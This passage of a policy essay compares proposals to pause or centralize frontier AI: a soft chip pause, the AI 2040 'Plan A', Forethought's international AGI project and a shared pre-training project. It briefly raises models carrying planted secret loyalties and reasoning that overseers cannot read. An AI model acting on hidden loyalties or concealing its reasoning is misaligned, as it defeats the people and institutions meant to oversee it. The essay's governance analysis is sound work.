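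Chips already in use would also lack the mechanism. If the world's computing power doubled every year and all new hardware had the mechanism, the share without it would take more than three years to fall to 10% and almost seven to fall to 1%. The soft pause is therefore little use to someone who expects a fast takeoff within a year or two. It also works only if chips remain a bottleneck and the danger is clear enough that at least one body refuses to sign.

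### Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding the disasters in the earlier scenario. *AI 2040* calls the plan "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries and force AI companies to be more transparent.

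Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips would go into data centers that inspectors from both countries could monitor.

Existing companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba, would keep training and selling models in those data centers, but the models would have to stay below a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising the limit once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment. They would give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons only when they were very confident that it was aligned, perhaps around 2040. People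 would still make everyday policy, but a decentralizer might reasonably see giving AI this authority as the greatest concentration of power in the plan.

The plan's other main feature is total research transparency. With few exceptions, anyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers see and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would remain secret.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR review the risks at several AI companies, would welcome this transparency. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, she repeats a friend's remark that the work was like checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors. In one exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks keeping what he was learning secret from his own manager. If the research were public, scientists could discuss it from the start, and rivals could point out when a company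 violated the spirit of a rule. Companies would also find it much harder to plant secret loyalties in their models.

Cotra doubts it will happen, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside audits. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers a compromise in which companies redact their research before sharing it, but then the public would learn only what the companies left in.

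### What would hold the deal together

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction." Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running.

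Davidson is sympathetic to the plan but worries that it would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Governments would hold back software from about 2030, while computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A cheater could also immediately use any published algorithms that the deal had banned.

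A country that caught its rival cheating might also decide not to retaliate. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage the punishment that is supposed to enforce the deal. By the plan's figures, in 2040 China would have a little more than half as much computing power as the United States. If both lost their exposed data centers, China would have a tenth as much, because the United States would have larger reserves outside the deal. Punishing an American violation would therefore worsen China's position. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, and could expect to lose its own.

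Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could start a war. It would also give AI the kind of power that people worried about misalignment most want to keep from it.

His main alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but destroying existing chips would be much harder. But software leaks more easily to secret projects. Models that improve through better software may also be harder to supervise than models that improve through more computing power, because people may be unable to read their reasoning.

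Davidson leans toward starting with software, but the choice depends partly on how likely misalignment is. Building up chips could lead to a faster intelligence explosion. That can't make things much worse if an explosion without a deal would almost certainly kill everyone, but it could if AI would otherwise progress gradually, with a 10% risk of extinction.

### Other objections to Plan A

The plan has detailed methods for catching cheaters but few for settling disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an episode in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and shout until China gives in. The critique argues that neither country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without better rules. A country that depended less on AI might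 trigger the mutual destruction to gain an advantage.

One of the plan's authors replied that muddling through with full transparency would be better than the present situation. That may make the deal desirable, but it gives neither government much reason to sign it.

Surveillance is another concern in the critique. Plan A would allow up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, for consumer AI services that keep no record of conversations, and 100 billion, a million times as many, for services without that protection. The author said the plan could work with far more computing for private services and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. But another commenter argued that governments able to carry out Plan A would have every reason to choose a version without the privacy protections.

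Other critics doubt that controlling chips would be enough. Researchers might discover a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, and under total transparency the whole world would then learn how to use it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden, large reductions in the computing power needed have been rare. Supporters add that companies would have less reason to look for new methods if they couldn't keep them secret. But Google voluntarily published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, so sharing doesn't necessarily stop discovery.

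Alexander accepts that AI will eventually need much less hardware, which is one reason the plan doesn't wait longer. He also doubts that any deal would last many decades. The New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023, expired in 2026.

Some people who favor an international halt still see value in Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that people and AI working together would find the right answers about alignment. But Soares thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely.

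### An AGI project with several key holders

Buterin and the AI Futures Project would let many companies keep building AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would instead give one project a monopoly on frontier training and divide control of it among nine founding countries. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later.

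Anyone outside the project would need its approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, which is 1,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Every founder's leaders would have access to a kill switch for its data centers, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model weights.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would require two-thirds. The other founders would together have 15%, so to pass a major decision the United States would need votes from nearly all of them or from some later members.

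The outline also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits this rule. The omission could matter because later members can buy another 23% of the project, and companies that buy shares don't get votes. If companies bought 22% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly the two-thirds it would need to make major decisions by itself.

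Physical control could matter more than votes. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, where American soldiers could seize a data center and try to disable its kill switch. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the switches. It suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those, but then a small founder could protest but not stop the project.

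The founders would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In a fast takeoff, five years could be far too long.

The outline appeals most to someone who expects a fast takeoff and thinks a monopoly could use its lead to slow down. Forethought expects it to be more feasible than a UN project but less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or even a war. The outline's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because AI may speed up its own development less than expected and companies may solve alignment for commercial reasons.

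### Centralizing only pre-training

A narrower version would centralize only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. One Western project would pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project could not sell products itself or use its AI for lobbying.

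Western companies would no longer race to train the largest models, and customers could still choose among suppliers. But the project would be allowed to use its models to do AI research, so it might have better AI than anyone else. If it planted a secret loyalty during pre-training, that loyalty could spread to every company's products.

The proposal also depends on pre-training being the main source of dangerous abilities. Buterin noted in *d/acc* that some newer models get more of their ability from extra computation when people use them. If companies could add dangerous abilities after pre-training, they would still race, and the project's safety tests would miss those abilities. Tighter limits on what companies could add would solve both problems, but would give the project or its regulator control over much more than pre-training.

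### Whether the limits would hold

| Design | What it centralizes | What remains divided | Who could most easily abuse it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | Power to stop industrial AI chips | Building and using AI | Any body that refuses to sign | Dangerous AI needs many chips; warnings come in time |
| Plan A | Limits on capability and the location of chips | Training and selling AI | The United States and China together | Both countries would punish cheating; few chips stay hidden |
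| Forethought's AGI project | Frontier training | Votes, weights and kill switches | The United States | A monopoly would slow down; other founders could restrain its leader |
| Pre-training project | The first stage of training | Products and customers | The project's managers | Later training adds little danger |

All four designs try to limit central power, but they would be hardest to enforce when AI became most valuable. Suppose a country would gain 100 units by cheating successfully and lose 300 if its rival retaliated. Cheating would benefit it on average only if the chance of retaliation were below 25%. If more powerful AI raised the gain to 900 units and the loss stayed the same, cheating would benefit it whenever the chance was below 75%. A threat that deterred cheating at first could therefore stop deterring it, even if the rival remained just as willing to carry it out.

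Narrow powers can also grow. Inspectors who enter a data center to look for banned training could later monitor political opponents. Buterin's signatures resist this better than Plan A's inspections because they reveal nothing about what a chip is doing. Outside access to research is harder to undo, since foreign scientists would keep what they had already learned, but a government could still hide new work.

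Having several key holders helps only if they are independent and can physically carry out their decisions. An expiry date also needs a clear default. If the founders of Forethought's proposed project failed to agree by the deadline, continuing the temporary arrangement would favor the United States. Stopping the project would give every founder a reason to bargain, but it would also let one founder hold up the rest, much as one body could under Buterin's three-signature rule.

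Governments are more likely to agree on a pause before they know who would benefit from it. Buterin suggests, in comments quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that skeptics and people worried about AI should agree now on what would justify one, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Skeptics could accept the deal because they expect none of these things to happen. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor it, because people have often ignored warning signs they once considered obvious. He has a point, but an agreement that started the pause automatically, unless several bodies voted to continue development, would be harder to ignore than a promise to reconsider.

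So far, American proposals for a brake would put the executive branch in control of it. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* and the two bills in Congress both appeared in July 2026. The bills would let cabinet secretaries issue emergency orders. The president can fire those secretaries, so a decentralizer would want a court or another independent body to review their orders quickly. The White House accord that followed in September created no shared brake.

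Governments could test a soft pause by stopping the chips for one planned day each year, which would reduce the year's computing power by about 0.3%. Hospitals and power companies would learn which services needed a backup, which would make a longer pause less harmful. Inspectors could look for data centers that kept running. The international bodies could also take turns refusing to sign, so governments could see whether the chips stopped when only one body objected.
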